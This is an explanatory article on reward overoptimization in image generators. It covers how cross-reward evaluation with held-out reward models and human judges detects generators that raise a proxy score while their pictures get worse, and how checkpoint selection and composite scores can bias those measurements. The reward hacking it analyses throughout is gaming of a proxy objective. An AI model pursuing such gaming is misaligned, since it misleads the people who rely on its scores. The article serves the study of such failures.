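# Cross-reward evaluation: measuring overoptimization in image generation with held-out reward models and human judges

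## What is an image reward model, and what does it mean to overoptimize one?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. An image reward model is a second network that takes the picture, usually with its prompt, and returns a score meant to predict how people would judge it. Developers use these scores to rank generators and to train them to produce higher-scoring pictures. The pictures improve at first, but after a point the score keeps rising while the pictures stay the same or get worse. This happens because the reward model only approximates human taste, and training pushes the generator toward pictures whose scores are too high. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking. They usually look for it with cross-reward evaluation, in which they train a generator to score well on one reward model and track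 its scores on others not used in training.

### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. To train a diffusion model, engineers mix random noise into a captioned picture and have the network predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats until a picture is left (*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, 2023). A flow model instead learns which way to move at each point along straight paths from samples of noise to real pictures, then follows those directions to generate a picture (Liu, He and Li, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, 2026). Generating one picture commonly takes dozens of steps, though engineers can compress a trained model into one that needs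 a single step.

Since the starting noise is random, the same prompt yields a different picture each time. A generator therefore defines a probability distribution over pictures for each prompt. Reward training shifts that distribution away from the distribution of the base model, which is the generator before reward training.

### Turning choices into a score

Annotators who supply data for a reward model mostly choose rather than grade: they see two pictures for one prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and applies to paired comparisons of any kind, connects those choices to scores. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with the symbols slightly changed, it reads:

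P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / β))

Here r is the score and β is a noise scale. The larger β is, the more often people pick the picture with the lower score. Equal scores give a probability of one half. *OneReward* (2025) outlines a way to fit a reward model to image pairs. The network scores both pictures, and engineers adjust its weights so that the formula gives a high probability to the picture the annotator chose. They do this by minimizing the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all the pairs. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the probabilities, and a score of 0.8 has no meaning by itself.

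Four reward models are common in image studies. The LAION aesthetic predictor grades a picture from 1 to 10 without regard to the prompt. It was trained on ratings of individual pictures rather than comparisons between pairs, and *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) puts the number of ratings at over 400,000. ImageReward scores a picture against its prompt and, according to *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025), builds on BLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. PickScore was trained on choices by users of a web application, who wrote their own prompts and then picked one of two pictures or declared a tie, according to *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026). HPSv2, the second Human Preference Score, was trained on about 798,000 choices between pictures from various generators.

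For *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 27,500 generated pictures as a good or bad match for its prompt. For "an apple and a deer", ImageReward gave 0.800 to a picture that the annotators called good and 1.453 to one that they called bad. With β set to 1, the formula converts this difference of 0.653 into 1 / (1 + exp(−0.653)), or about 0.66, so ImageReward predicts that people would choose the bad picture about two times out of three.

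PickScore ranked the same two pictures correctly, scoring the good one 0.227 and the bad one 0.208. With β at 1, that gap of 0.019 would amount to roughly a coin flip (a 50.5 percent preference for the good picture), but with β at 0.01 it becomes an 87 percent preference. The sizes of gains on different reward models are therefore hard to compare until someone puts them on a common scale.

Such errors occur even on ordinary pictures from a base model, before any optimization. On the benchmark of Kim and colleagues, given a random good picture and a random bad one for the same prompt, PickScore ranks the good one higher about 73 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the kind of prompt, and ImageReward does so about 66 to 77 percent of the time.

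The situation has not obviously improved with better generators. *CAST* (2026) reports that PickScore and HPSv2 are still the predominant training rewards, yet PickScore scores differ little between today's strong generators. On 307,772 images from four of them, the average PickScore per generator ranged only from 0.887 to 0.907 on the paper's scale, and the scores spread by less than 5 percent of their mean. GenEval 2, a test that checks the requirements in a prompt one at a time, gave a spread of roughly 18 to 23 percent on the same images. PickScore's narrow spread may be partly justified if the images are about equally attractive, but it still leaves training to rely on very small differences, where a reward model's quirks can matter most.

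### Raising the score, and raising it too far

Developers can optimize against a reward model in several ways. Policy-gradient methods treat the denoising steps as a sequence of decisions and make the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. Methods that send gradients through the reward model, such as the one in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), compute how each of the generator's weights affects the score and change the weights to raise it. Noise optimization, which Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) use in *ReNO*, adjusts the starting noise of a single picture to raise its score. Best-of-N sampling generates N pictures for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. These last two methods don't change the generator's weights.

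The reward model that a developer optimizes an image generator against is called the training reward, or proxy, because it stands in for what people want. The gold standard is the measure treated as the truth when checking the proxy, ideally careful human judgement. A held-out reward is a reward model used only to score the optimized generator, not to train it or to choose which saved version to keep. Overoptimization means continuing to raise the proxy score after the gold standard has stopped improving or started to fall.

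Published definitions of reward hacking agree that the proxy score rises, but they differ on the gold standard used to show that the images got worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses human judgment: scores rise, yet people judge the images to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers instead to worse performance on the "true underlying objective". Researchers can test for the first by asking people, but the second definition doesn't specify who knows the true objective.

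Overoptimization is sometimes obvious from the pictures. In *PRDP* (2024), Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained for 250 epochs on 45 prompts, each a common animal name, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the proxy reward. When trained with a policy-gradient method and no constraint keeping it close to the base model, it ended up producing similar pictures for every prompt. The predictor never receives the prompt, so its score could not reflect whether a picture showed the requested animal. HPSv2 and PickScore, which do receive the prompt, served as held-out rewards. Other failures are less obvious. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes reward models that overvalue bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and people in the frame. It shows a picture optimized for HPSv3, a newer relative of HPSv2, that scores well but breaks specific instructions in its prompt. Overoptimization can also happen without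 training. When Kim and colleagues used the image-text network BLIP-2 to select the best of 16, 64 and 256 pictures, selecting from the larger pools gave worse pictures.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, explain why this happens by separating a "genuine" reward, such as people's true aesthetic ratings, from the "nominal" reward that a network learns from a finite sample of them. The nominal reward is accurate near the sample, but nothing keeps optimization there, and the highest nominal scores may lie among pictures unlike anything in the data. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) observed this with a proxy fitted to a dataset of photographs. The learned score grew quickly while the pictures drifted outside the range of images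 the base model produces.

### The proxy and the gold standard in text models

Finding the turning point requires gold scores for many outputs at many levels of optimization, and collecting that many human labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human labelers. Their outputs were written answers from language models.

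They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, held out a tenth of these synthetic comparisons for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

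At first both scores rise. Then the curves separate: the proxy score goes on rising, while the gold score levels off and falls. To measure the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, so picking the best of 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 units. With d for the square root of this divergence, and the starting score set to zero, the gold score follows:

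best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β (unrelated to the noise scale in the Bradley-Terry formula) sets how fast overoptimization reduces it. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, so it was a prediction for the larger values of N, not just a fit. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not increase overoptimization, as the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for both sizes.

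The fall in the gold score is more informative than the gap between the curves. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, optimization would partly select for noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy (half as fast if the variances were equal) but never fall. The fall therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained, and Uehara and colleagues give the same explanation for images.

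The design is still in use. Aouad and colleagues ran it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that a proxy could deliver grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Because that square root rises by only about 40 percent when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, more preference data allows only a little more optimization.

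### Why image studies borrow their gold standard

All of these curves come from text, so whether images follow the same formulas has to be tested separately. Liu and colleagues consider reward models for visual tasks more prone to hacking.

It is possible in principle to build a synthetic gold standard for images. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) did something close to this by replacing the last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, with a random one and treating the output as the true reward. A second, learned reward model then steered the generator, so that predicted and true rewards could be compared directly. The true reward was known exactly, but it favored colorful, vivid natural scenes because of its random layer and wasn't based on human preferences. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) instead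 treats the LAION aesthetic predictor as the true reward and fits a proxy to 15,360 of its scores. It also reports ImageReward and HPS as "unseen rewards". Most image studies use this second kind of check, optimizing one public reward model and evaluating with others.

In Gao and colleagues' design, the proxy learned from the gold model's labels, so wherever the two disagree, the proxy is wrong by definition. PickScore did not learn from HPSv2, so if one score rises while the other falls, either could be wrong.

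Another difference is the relative strength of the two models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxy, to mimic human preferences too complex for a finite network to capture. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) switched to GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model for its larger policies, on the grounds that the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. PickScore and HPSv2 have no such ranking, and both start from the same kind of pretrained network.

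A borrowed reward model can serve as the gold standard when there is an independent way to check it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied language models on mathematics problems and used as gold the public reward model that did best at selecting among 64 answers. They measured overoptimization as the area between the proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve, then measured it again with the correctness of the answers in place of the gold score. For each of 16 ways of testing reward models, they calculated how well the test results tracked each measure, and the two r² values never differed by more than about 0.11. That is decent support for the borrowed model, but the check was possible only because mathematics problems have right answers. Without such a check, a gold model has no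 independent standing as a measure of quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of story writing, calls its own gold model a "learned anchor".

*Reward-Instruct* (2025) states the assumption behind judging images with a held-out reward model. Images that deserve a high score should get one from every reward model, while the artifacts that inflate one model's score are random and do not inflate the others'. Eyring and colleagues combine several reward models to guard against hacking for a similar reason, since each model learned from different prompts and preferences. If the assumption holds, a held-out reward model will expose flaws that the proxy missed. Gao and colleagues had already listed substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic setting might not transfer to the real world.

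The benchmark with the apple and the deer also contains a pair of pictures for "a book and a teddy bear". CLIP (another network that matches images with text), BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore all gave the higher score to the picture that the annotators had labeled bad. One pair can't show how common this is, but anyone who had optimized for the score of one of these models and checked the result with the other three would have found nothing wrong. We therefore need a reason to treat an existing reward model as the gold standard.

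## How is a cross-reward evaluation carried out?

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-reward evaluation as a way to measure overoptimization in diffusion models. The two earlier training methods it used for comparison had relied on a person to look at the images and stop training in time, which is slow and produces no number to compare. The procedure is simple, but the result can change with the choice of checkpoints and with how researchers combine scores that have different units.

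### The procedure

Researchers first choose a training reward, then a held-out reward. Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 in separate runs on the LAION aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore. The held-out reward was ImageReward for the aesthetic run, PickScore for the HPSv2 run, and HPSv2 for the PickScore run.

A held-out reward is useful only if it detects damage that the training reward misses. A generator trained on the aesthetic predictor can lose the requested subject without lowering its training reward, but its ImageReward score should fall when that happens. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) reversed this pair, training on ImageReward and checking with the aesthetic predictor, because the two goals might conflict. That check is weaker in one respect, since the aesthetic predictor can't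 detect when a picture ignores its prompt. If HPSv2 is paired with PickScore, both scores may rise whether or not the pictures improve, because both models predict general human preference.

The evaluator then fixes the prompts and random seeds. Zhang and colleagues used 45 animal names for the aesthetic and PickScore runs and 802 prompts from HPSv2's dataset for the HPSv2 run. With the same seed, every generator starts from the same noise, so a difference between two pictures comes from the training rather than from chance.

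Sampling settings must also stay fixed because they can change scores as much as training does. For example, classifier-free guidance pushes each denoising step harder toward the prompt. In *DiffusionNFT* (2025), turning guidance on for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before reward training raises ImageReward from −0.58 to 0.85 and PickScore from 20.51 to 22.34 (many papers multiply PickScore by 100). The paper compares generators trained without guidance. For those trained to render text, however, it turns guidance on when computing scores other than text rendering, to compensate for poor generalization. The paper discloses this, but those held-out scores partly measure the effect of guidance.

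During training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the generator's weights. Each checkpoint generates pictures for the fixed prompts, and the researchers average the training reward and the held-out reward over those pictures. Zhang and colleagues plotted the training reward on the horizontal axis and the held-out reward on the vertical axis, so each method traces a curve. Other papers put training steps on the horizontal axis, as *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* does for runs of about 3,000 steps.

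Zhang and colleagues treated a "decline or slow rise" in the held-out score as a sign of overoptimization. A decline is much better evidence, because random noise in the training reward could produce a slow rise by itself. When the two scores have different units, "slow" has no fixed meaning, so in practice it means slower than another method's curve.

Finally, researchers repeat the cross-reward evaluation on prompts that the generator did not see in training. Zhang and colleagues used eight new animals, such as "snail" and "octopus", and four prompts that specify a color, a count, a combination or a place, such as "Four wolves in the park". Zhang, Shen and colleagues instead measured the training reward on the same four prompts, and their method raised the aesthetic score from 5.745 to 8.163 when the generator took eight denoising steps. This shows that the learned change carries over to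 new prompts, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking, because a hacked style would carry over just as well.

Zhang and colleagues were testing TDPO, which adds a small network (the critic) that estimates the reward at every denoising step. A variant, TDPO-R, also resets the critic's active neurons every ten epochs. In all three pairings, the held-out score fared better under TDPO and TDPO-R than under DDPO, the best-known policy-gradient method, or AlignProp, which sends gradients through the reward model. The advantage persisted on the unseen prompts. When the researchers increased DDPO's weight updates from 2 to 100 per epoch, the training reward climbed faster and the held-out curve got worse.

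### Why compare methods at equal training reward?

Suppose one method raises the training reward twice as fast as another. After the same number of steps, the faster method has moved further from the base model, and its held-out score may have dropped more. The slower method may look safer only because it has moved less, and its held-out score could drop by the same amount once it has moved as far.

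Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show the size of this effect in *GDRO*. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev to write legible words in its pictures, using a text-recognition program's accuracy as the reward. Their method, GDRO, reached an accuracy of 0.872 after 300 steps, and a rival method, Flow-GRPO, reached 0.871 after 160. At these matched points, GDRO's pictures scored 3.237 for style and Flow-GRPO's scored 3.177 on UnifiedReward, a separate reward model that uses a scale from 1 to 5. By step 400, Flow-GRPO's accuracy had risen to 0.954 and its style score had fallen to 3.053. Comparing that checkpoint with GDRO at step 300 would make the style gap three times as large, mostly because Flow-GRPO had optimized further.

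In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared methods at similar training reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, including their own (SGPO), until each model's aesthetic score approached 6.0, and then compared the models on twelve other metrics. SGPO scored 0.998 on ImageReward, against 0.916 for the base model and 0.897 for DDPO. On HPSv2, every trained model scored below the base model's 0.280, with SGPO at 0.278 and DDPO at 0.266.

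The final aesthetic scores were only loosely matched, ranging from 5.959 to 6.072. The gain over the base model's score of 5.514 matters more than the final score. SGPO gained 0.453 and TDPO gained 0.558, so TDPO was optimized 23 percent further. TDPO had the worst ImageReward in the comparison, at 0.676. The loose match probably doesn't explain all of TDPO's lower ImageReward, but a table with one checkpoint per method can't show how much it explains.

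TDPO's poor result is also surprising because TDPO had beaten DDPO when Zhang and colleagues trained on the aesthetic predictor and checked with ImageReward. Yan and colleagues found the opposite order. The two studies used slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, and each group found that its own method did best. I would therefore be cautious about a ranking of methods from only one research group.

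Comparing methods along a whole curve is better than comparing them at a single matched reward level, because the ranking could change with the level. Yan and colleagues also compared methods at several levels and report that SGPO stayed ahead throughout, with slight deterioration once the aesthetic score passed about 7. Sometimes the curves barely overlap. The rival methods tested by Zhang, Shen and colleagues could not reach the higher ImageReward levels within a reasonable training budget, so no comparison was possible at those levels.

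### A worked example

A table in the supplement to *PRDP* shows how to read such results. It covers the aesthetic-predictor experiment in which DDPO ended up producing similar pictures for every prompt. PRDP is an alternative training method that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, so a larger β keeps the generator closer to that model. This β is unrelated to the noise scale in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each row is an average over 2,880 pictures, 64 for each of the 45 animal prompts, with the same seeds for every generator.

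| Generator | Aesthetic score (training reward) | HPSv2 (held out) | PickScore (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (base) | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO raised the aesthetic score, the training reward, by 4.03, but both held-out scores fell below the base model's, HPSv2 by 0.0207 and PickScore by 0.0166. The pictures had also visibly stopped following the prompts, so this is a clear case of overoptimization. PRDP with β = 0.1 raised the training reward slightly more and lost slightly less on both held-out scores. The two training rewards are close enough for a fair comparison, and PRDP does a little better, though according to *PRDP* its pictures had the same problem.

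With β = 10, the aesthetic score still rose by 1.96, and both held-out scores ended above the base model's. The two rows show that a strong penalty stops the generator before the damage, which is useful, but stopping DDPO early might do the same. DDPO must have passed through an aesthetic score of 7.45 on its way to 9.52, and the table doesn't give its held-out scores at that point, which may have been fine too. The table therefore doesn't show whether PRDP with a large β is much safer than DDPO.

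The row for β = 1 is the hardest to interpret, because PickScore is 0.0044 above the base model's and HPSv2 is 0.0042 below. A researcher would report an improvement if they had held out only PickScore, but overoptimization if they had held out only HPSv2, and the table doesn't show which conclusion is right. All the scores also come from the training prompts, so they don't show what happens on new ones.

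### Putting the scores on one scale

A loss of 0.0207 on HPSv2 looks tiny beside a gain of 4.03 on the aesthetic scale, but the units have nothing in common. One remedy is to ask how large each change is compared with the ordinary variation between the base model's pictures:

standardized change = (average after training − base average) / standard deviation of the base model's scores

*PRDP* gives no standard deviations, so a reader can't calculate this exactly. For a rough illustration we can borrow some from Zhang, Shen and colleagues, who measured how much scores varied across 128 samples from generators fine-tuned from SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few steps. For one version of their method at 16 steps, the standard deviations were about 0.26 for the aesthetic score, 0.0105 for HPSv2 and 0.010 for PickScore. Dividing the changes in the table by these gives:

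| Generator | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | +15.5 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | +16.2 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | +12.0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | +7.5 | +0.05 | +0.6 |

DDPO's losses no longer look tiny. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread before and after training, a drop of two standard deviations means that a random DDPO picture would outscore a random base picture on HPSv2 only about 8 percent of the time. The HPSv2 gain for β = 10 is now almost zero, so it is better described as "no measurable harm" than as "improvement".

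These figures depend heavily on the borrowed spread. Another version of the same method had an aesthetic standard deviation of only 0.13, which would roughly double every number in the first column. Similarly, if a real base model's pictures are all alike, the spread is small and every change looks large. Researchers also have to decide whether to measure the spread across all prompts or among pictures for the same prompt. Pooling all prompts adds the differences between easy and hard prompts to the denominator, which makes the changes look smaller.

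Even with the right spread, an average drop of two standard deviations could mean either that every picture got somewhat worse or that some collapsed completely while the rest stayed the same. Scaling also treats one standard deviation of HPSv2 as equal to one of PickScore, although people might care about one and not notice the other. And a gain of 15 standard deviations on the aesthetic predictor is far outside the variation used to define the unit, so it's probably a poor measure of how much more beautiful the pictures are.

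The uncertainty of an average score is smaller than the spread of scores across individual pictures. With 2,880 independent pictures, the standard error of the average would be about 1/54 of the standard deviation. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the pictures share only 45 prompts. Even so, a change in the average can be statistically significant but too small for anyone to see in the pictures.

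### Combining several scores into one

Some researchers merge several held-out scores into a single number, which makes curves easier to draw but adds assumptions. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, define a composite "gold score" that is meant to capture image quality:

G = (H/H₀ + I/I₀ + U/U₀) / 3

H, I and U are the average scores from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and the subscript 0 marks the base model's averages. The base model therefore has a G of 1. All three averages use the same set of prompts, written for PickScore, even when the training prompts were of a different kind.

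For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO, the composite G fell in two of three tasks. Training on GenEval, which checks object counts, colors and positions, raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.94 while G fell to 0.84. Training on text rendering raised the text-rendering score from 0.58 to 0.94 while G fell to 0.88. But training on PickScore raised G to 1.16, even though Wang, Liang and colleagues saw distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across random seeds. The composite can detect a problem only if at least one of its parts responds to it, and here all three rose. This could be because the reward models are similar. Reward models that score one picture at a time also can't detect faces that repeat across pictures.

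According to the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, evaluators compared 100 pairs of pictures for the GenEval and text-rendering tasks and clearly preferred the new method's pictures for quality. They did not compare any for the PickScore task, where human judgments might have resolved the conflict between the gold score and the visible damage.

Another problem with the formula is that it divides one score by another, even though the zero point of a reward model fitted to comparisons is arbitrary. In the PickScore run, ImageReward rose from 1.06 to 1.40, a ratio of 1.32. Adding 5 to every ImageReward score would lower that ratio to 1.06 and G from 1.16 to 1.07, without changing the pictures or the predicted preferences. The formula also fails when the base score is negative. The unguided model in *DiffusionNFT* starts at −0.58, so an improvement to +0.58 would give a ratio of −1. Averaging standardized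 changes would avoid both problems.

Wang, Chen and colleagues take a different approach and adjust the training reward itself. Their corrected score is

r_corrected = r × (û − 3) + 0.2

where r is the training reward and û is the average of UnifiedReward's grades for prompt alignment, coherence and style. They subtract 3 because û mostly falls between 3 and 4, and they add 0.2 only to make the charts easier to draw. The idea is that a high reward should count for less when UnifiedReward's grades fall.

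For text rendering, the base model has r = 0.584 and û = 3.426, which gives a corrected score of 0.449. Flow-GRPO at step 160 has r = 0.871 and û = 3.400, which gives 0.548. At step 400, it has r = 0.954 and û = 3.295, and the corrected score falls to 0.481. GDRO ranks first with either its published corrected score of 0.570 or the 0.565 that the formula gives from its published components.

The constant 3 determines how much quality a developer can trade for reward. If we subtract 2 instead, Flow-GRPO scores 1.420 at step 160 and 1.435 at step 400, so the step-400 checkpoint, which Wang, Chen and colleagues describe as severely hacked, now ranks higher. UnifiedReward's grades are the same in both calculations, so a turning point on the corrected curve depends partly on the formula.

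For GenEval, they left out the alignment grade because it rose as the hacking got worse. They reasonably explain that GenEval prompts only list objects and their attributes, so a picture can lose all its other detail and still match the prompt. But they made this change after seeing which way the grade moved. If we put alignment back in, Flow-GRPO's corrected score no longer falls between steps 680 and 920, but goes from 0.507 to 0.509.

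Wang, Chen and colleagues checked the general conclusion with people. For text rendering, 21 participants looked at 20 sets of four pictures and chose the one with the best overall quality in each. They picked GDRO 34 percent of the time, the base model 33 percent, Flow-GRPO at 0.87 accuracy 18 percent, and Flow-GRPO at 0.95 accuracy 8 percent. These results are better evidence than the corrected score that Flow-GRPO's pictures got worse, but they don't validate the particular exchange rate in the formula. The researchers acknowledge that UnifiedReward can't measure the degree of hacking precisely.

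### How a held-out reward stops being held out

A held-out reward model can influence the result even if it supplies no training signal. This happens most easily when a researcher saves many checkpoints, picks the one with the highest held-out score, and reports that score as the result. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their measured scores differed only by random error, the highest score would on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations of that error above the true value. Picking the peak also hides the decline that the evaluation is supposed to find, because the reported checkpoint comes from just before it.

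Using a held-out reward model to decide when to stop training is probably a good idea for anyone who wants a usable generator. But that model has then influenced the choice of checkpoint, so the checkpoint needs to be tested with a different reward model.

Tuning a method on the held-out score causes the same problem more slowly. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared group sizes and penalty strengths for GDRO using both the original and corrected scores. They chose a penalty strength of 12 for text rendering and 6 for GenEval, then compared GDRO with other methods on the corrected score. When developing TDPO-R, Zhang and colleagues similarly compared several ways of resetting neurons by training on the aesthetic predictor and evaluating with ImageReward. That pairing is also one of the three in their main comparison. The other two pairings are a cleaner test because the reset experiments did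 not use them.

Neither case involves training on the held-out reward, and the bias may be small. But it favors the new method, because researchers usually try more settings for their own method than for the baselines.

The standard remedy for this in machine learning is to split the data into a training set, a validation set for making choices and a test set for the final result. Reward models can be split the same way. Wang, Liang and colleagues come close to this in their GenEval and text-rendering runs, where they monitored training with PickScore and reported the composite of three other reward models. The split gives only partial protection if the validation and test rewards make the same mistakes.

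*ReCAST* (2026) uses a stricter design, with five training rewards and four held-out judges: the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, HPSv3 and a newer version of UnifiedReward. It repeats every run with three seeds and scores the final checkpoint of each, so nobody can pick a favorable one afterwards. However, the final checkpoints match in training steps but not necessarily in training reward, which brings back the problem of comparing a fast method with a slow one. Researchers could avoid both problems by choosing a few levels of training reward in advance and scoring the first checkpoint that reaches each level, regardless of its held-out scores.

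## What happens to the other scores when one reward is optimized?

When researchers train an image generator on one reward, its other scores sometimes all rise. In other runs, scores that measure similar things rise together while the rest fall, or nearly every held-out score falls. The result depends on the training method, the base model and the length of training as well as the reward, so a single run is weak evidence about a reward model in general.

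### An early check against human labels

Kim and colleagues first tested the reward models themselves. Their benchmark, TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment), includes the apple and the deer. Of its 550 prompts, 300 name two objects, 150 ask for one to six of the same object, and 100 come from existing prompt collections. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 50 pictures for each prompt, and a picture counted as good if at least two of three annotators accepted it.

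ImageReward and PickScore, which were trained on human choices, separated good pictures from bad ones better than the general-purpose networks CLIP and BLIP-2. All four did worst on counting. For prompts such as "three deer", CLIP scored a random good picture above a random bad one 60 percent of the time, and BLIP-2 did so 57 percent.

The researchers then fine-tuned the same generator on each reward. Some runs used DDPO, and others used a weaker method that trains on the 10 highest-scoring of 100 pictures for each prompt. Sample pictures from the generators tuned on ImageReward and PickScore show missing or extra objects, wrong counts and ignored spatial relations. But annotators had also rejected 58 percent of the base model's pictures on the benchmark, so a few samples can't show how many of these failures came from the training.

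The human comparisons don't settle this either, because they all involve a generator trained on the researchers' own reward, TextNorm. TextNorm adjusts a picture's score by comparing it with the scores the same picture gets for similar but wrong prompts. In the DDPO runs, the TextNorm-tuned generator lost to the base model in 15 percent of comparisons on prompt matching and 33 percent on image quality. It lost to the ImageReward-tuned generator in 29 and 36 percent, and to the PickScore-tuned one in 25 and 47 percent.

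The two reward-tuned generators thus did somewhat better against this shared opponent than the base model did. Indirect comparisons like this are unreliable, but they give no sign that the average picture had become worse than the base model's. That may be because the researchers chose the earliest checkpoint at which the most pictures beat the base model on the training reward, and this checkpoint probably came before the worst damage. The samples suggest that heavy optimization can spoil some pictures, but the study doesn't measure how often.

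### Eight scores and four training rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues tracked many more scores in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds a picture from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, in a version with 1 billion parameters and another with 7 billion. In separate runs, the training reward was:

- HPS, the human preference score.
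- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- HPS and the detector together.

Besides these three scores, they tracked the aesthetic predictor, PickScore, UnifiedReward, DeQA (which rates image quality) and VQAScore (which measures how well a picture matches its prompt). The table gives the trends they describe for the smaller model trained on a single reward.

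| Training reward | Rose | Fell | No consistent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Detector, ORM | PickScore, VQAScore, UnifiedReward |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | PickScore, VQAScore, UnifiedReward |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | PickScore, VQAScore, UnifiedReward |

Combining HPS and the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains. The larger model behaved similarly, and training it on the detector also raised ORM, probably because both scores depend on recognizable objects.

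The HPS run scored better on the aesthetic predictor, worse on the detector, and about the same on PickScore, so a researcher's conclusion about whether training worked depends on which score they hold out. PickScore's failure to rise is the most surprising result, since PickScore, like HPS, was built to predict human preference. Hong and colleagues plotted the run only up to step 1,200 because its scores collapse soon afterwards, so even the gains in the first row were temporary.

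Some drops are also more serious than others. When the detector score drops, the generator has probably become worse at including the requested objects, which anyone can check. The drop in HPS after detector training is harder to interpret, because those pictures had simpler scenes centered on the objects, which may lower a preference score even when the prompt described nothing more.

### Can the scores detect flawed pictures?

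Some damage, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head, appeared under all four training rewards. To test whether reward models penalize such flaws, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one flawed, for the same prompt. A reward model earned 1 point for scoring the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie, and nothing for scoring the flawed picture higher. The last column below excludes ties.

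| Reward model | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

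The 202 pairs are too few to distinguish the results for HPS and DeQA from chance. The aesthetic predictor did worse than chance, by more than luck would easily explain, so it can't serve as a check for this kind of damage. Training on it may encourage the flaws.

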